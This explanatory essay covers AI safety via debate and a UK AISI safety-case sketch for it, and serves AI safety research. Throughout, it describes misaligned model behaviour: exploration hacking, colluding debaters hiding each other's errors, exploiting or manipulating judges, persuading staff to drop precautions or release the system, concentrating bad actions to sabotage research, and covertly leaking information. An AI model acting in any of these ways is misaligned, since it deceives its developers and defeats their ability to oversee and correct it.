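Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. Suppose a debater would raise a winning objection once in a million debates. Over 10,000 training debates, there is about a 1% chance that the objection comes up. Both debaters' scores may level off, as they would at an equilibrium, even though one of them could do much better. A developer therefore can't conclude from level scores that training has found the best strategies.

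A model might also avoid a successful strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) engineered models to resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks and found that simple forms of this resistance were detectable. They warned that exploration hacking could undermine safety cases based on debate.

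Two debaters could use the same behaviour to collude, each keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. Debate's zero-sum reward doesn't prevent this if neither ever tries pointing one out. In the comments on the forum version of the sketch, UK AISI's team replied that a debater who ignores a flaw gives up a reward. Evidence that the debaters aren't missing any large rewards would therefore count against collusion.

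The team has several ideas for getting such evidence but doesn't know whether any will work. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, they would take this as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But if Bob is a copy of the same model, he may be exploration hacking too. Another is to have a trusted model generate many candidate moves and pick the best, which gives a lower bound on what more training should be able to find.

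Writing Bob as a program would solve part of the problem, because he would make every objection the rules call for. Alice could still avoid arguments that would have won, and rules can only reward her for arguments she makes.

One reader of UK AISI's post argued that exploration guarantees contain most of the difficulty of aligning an AI system. For example, a model may know a password that people can easily check but that it would almost never produce by exploring at random. A guarantee that covered such cases would let developers get the model to reveal anything it knows that people can verify. The reader thought such a model would already be close to aligned.

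This seems right for a guarantee that must cover every possible secret. The reader was more hopeful about handling particular cases at limited levels of capability, and the sketch concerns a system only slightly better than people. But the reader also pointed out that even cooperative debaters would probably keep improving with more training, so developers would need another way to decide when the debaters were good enough.

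### When the judge is wrong

In a formal protocol, the whole verdict depends on one small judgement. In free-form debate, the judge weighs many points, so a mistake about one of them may not matter. The majority of five independent judgements, each with a 90% chance of being right, would be right about 99% of the time. But the points in a real debate aren't independent, because the same misleading framing can affect all of them. A longer transcript also gives debaters more chances to influence the judge through tone or repetition.

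UK AISI's team gives two reasons to expect better judgements from recursive debate than from direct human supervision. People can often recognise a good criticism that they couldn't have thought of themselves. In recursive debate, they also judge only one subclaim, which is usually easier than judging a whole answer.

The researchers expect random mistakes to average out over training. Systematic mistakes are more serious because debaters can learn to exploit them. Suppose people always get the same 1% of small questions wrong. A three-round debate with 99 subclaims at each step has 970,299 possible final questions, so people would answer about 9,700 of them wrongly. If a dishonest Bob knew which questions those were, he could steer the debate to one of them and beat an honest Alice every time.

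A programmed Bob wouldn't steer the debate, but Alice could still word her subclaims to exploit people's biases. The researchers suggest a rule that lets debaters block questions people are likely to be biased about. Someone would still have to know which questions those are, or establish it in another debate.

In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so errors can come from the people or from the imitation. Trial debates on subjects like mathematics can show how often human judges are right, though the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. The model may also imitate people poorly or deliberately misrepresent what they would say. UK AISI's team hopes this model can be much less capable than the debaters, because it only needs to judge as well as a person in a narrow field.

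Another reader worried that debaters would lead judges to unfamiliar types of questions during training. A person who has never thought about a type of question may give a confused answer, or need a lot of time and philosophical reasoning to give a good one. A debater might also stumble on an unusual wording that drastically affects the judge.

Irving broadly agreed and suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the final questions differ too much from ones people usually get right. He compared this to using Newton's physics without knowing relativity. Engineers know the speeds and sizes at which people have tested it, so they can decline to use it outside that range. The reader replied that nobody can draw such a boundary for philosophical ideas, and that people who accept a wrong idea are hard to talk out of it. Even with a clear boundary, the protocol becomes less useful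 with every question it declines to answer.

### Manipulating the judge

One reader of the sketch found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would learn to explain subtle truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. The zero-sum reward doesn't prevent this, because it rewards winning by any means. If both debaters are much better at manipulating people than people are at resisting, each does best by becoming the better manipulator, and the truth may have little effect on who wins.

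UK AISI's team replied that they were also unsure and wanted to see experiments with better debaters. They thought recursive debate made honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative argument that it could hide among many other claims in a human-style debate.

This is a good answer to tactics that depend on volume or evasion, which OpenAI's team saw in free-text debates. It is less convincing against manipulation that works within one short exchange, because training would select for that kind of manipulation. The danger depends on the debate's final question. A skilled debater has little room to persuade the judge about which version of a software library is running, because the judge can look it up, but has much more room when the question is whether a statistical assumption is "justified".

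The team assumed in its sketch that the debaters wouldn't be extremely superhuman, but the reader expected little time between AI systems that are competent enough to help and ones that are radically superhuman. The reader also thought the debaters might persuade people to let them out of the restricted setting. The team conceded that its argument that the setting was safe was the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the debaters could persuade staff to abandon the precautions.

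### After training

A model may behave honestly in training and differently afterwards, either because it meets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. In the sketch, debates therefore continue while the model is in use. They cover every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results.

This works only if the company can tolerate the mistakes made before the next update. Suppose the worst possible decision costs $100 and the company retrains after every 1,000 decisions. The company could then lose up to $100,000 between updates. If a single decision could let the system escape, no retraining schedule would be frequent enough.

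Even a low error rate can allow sabotage if the errors are concentrated in the same runs. Suppose a research run involves 1,000 actions, and producing a convincing false paper takes 50 bad ones. A 2% error rate averages 20 bad actions per run, but the average is the same if 40% of runs contain 50 bad actions and the rest contain none. The researchers reset the datacentre so that bad actions can't build up across runs, but a model could still concentrate its errors in runs on a particular topic.

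The average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate allows this kind of concentration. The protocol of Li and colleagues can catch a false answer to any individual question, but only if the company pays to run the debate enough times and the judge is right about the topic.

The sketch adds a stricter check for the finished paper. A copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 30% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about 0.2% of the time. An honest paper with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all five about 77% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the judge has a blind spot, because a paper that exploits it can pass every debate.

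### What a correct verdict can reveal

Debaters can be honest and reach the right verdict while still telling the judge something they shouldn't. Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026). They give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

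Even a correct answer chosen without any such aim can reveal extra information. Suppose a list contains four suitable entries, three in the first half and one in the second, and a program returns one of the four at random. The answer is always correct, but it comes from the first half three times out of four, so it is evidence about where the suitable entries are.

Holland and colleagues analysed doubly-efficient debate, whose rules tolerate small errors in Alice's predictions of human answers. Alice can use that tolerance to convey unrelated information with almost no effect on her chance of winning. She can convey very little at each step, but the total grows with the length of the debate. Larger deviations convey more but make Bob more likely to object.

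As a partial remedy, the researchers let Bob challenge a series of predictions that are all biased in the same direction. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as one detectable in a single step. But the judge must check all 100 steps, which uses up some of the effort debate was supposed to save. The remedy also covers only persistent bias in one direction, and the researchers don't claim that it keeps a transcript confidential.

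In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues asked whether someone could verify an AI system's conclusion without learning anything about the confidential evidence behind it. For example, an employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the employee's medical records. Cryptographers call a proof zero knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Such proofs exist for many ordinary computations, but the researchers prove that they can't exist for every computation that consults an outside source, even if the verifier is allowed much more time than usual.

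Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test. If the verifier never asks the laboratory about that molecule, a dishonest company could invent the results and send the same messages as an honest one. The verifier has to ask about the molecule to tell the difference, and so has to know what it is. The formal proof uses an artificial source whose answers are random, so tests on other molecules give no information about this one.

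Adding an opponent doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can give it to the judge. If only the company's side knows it, the opponent and the judge can share what they learn, so together they are equivalent to a single verifier. The proof rules out a method that works for every case, but particular tasks may still allow private checking.

The same researchers propose digital signatures for checking sensitive arguments, and these also avoid this problem. The company proves that it holds a signed pass for every test without showing the verifier the results. The laboratory still learns the molecule, and the verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.
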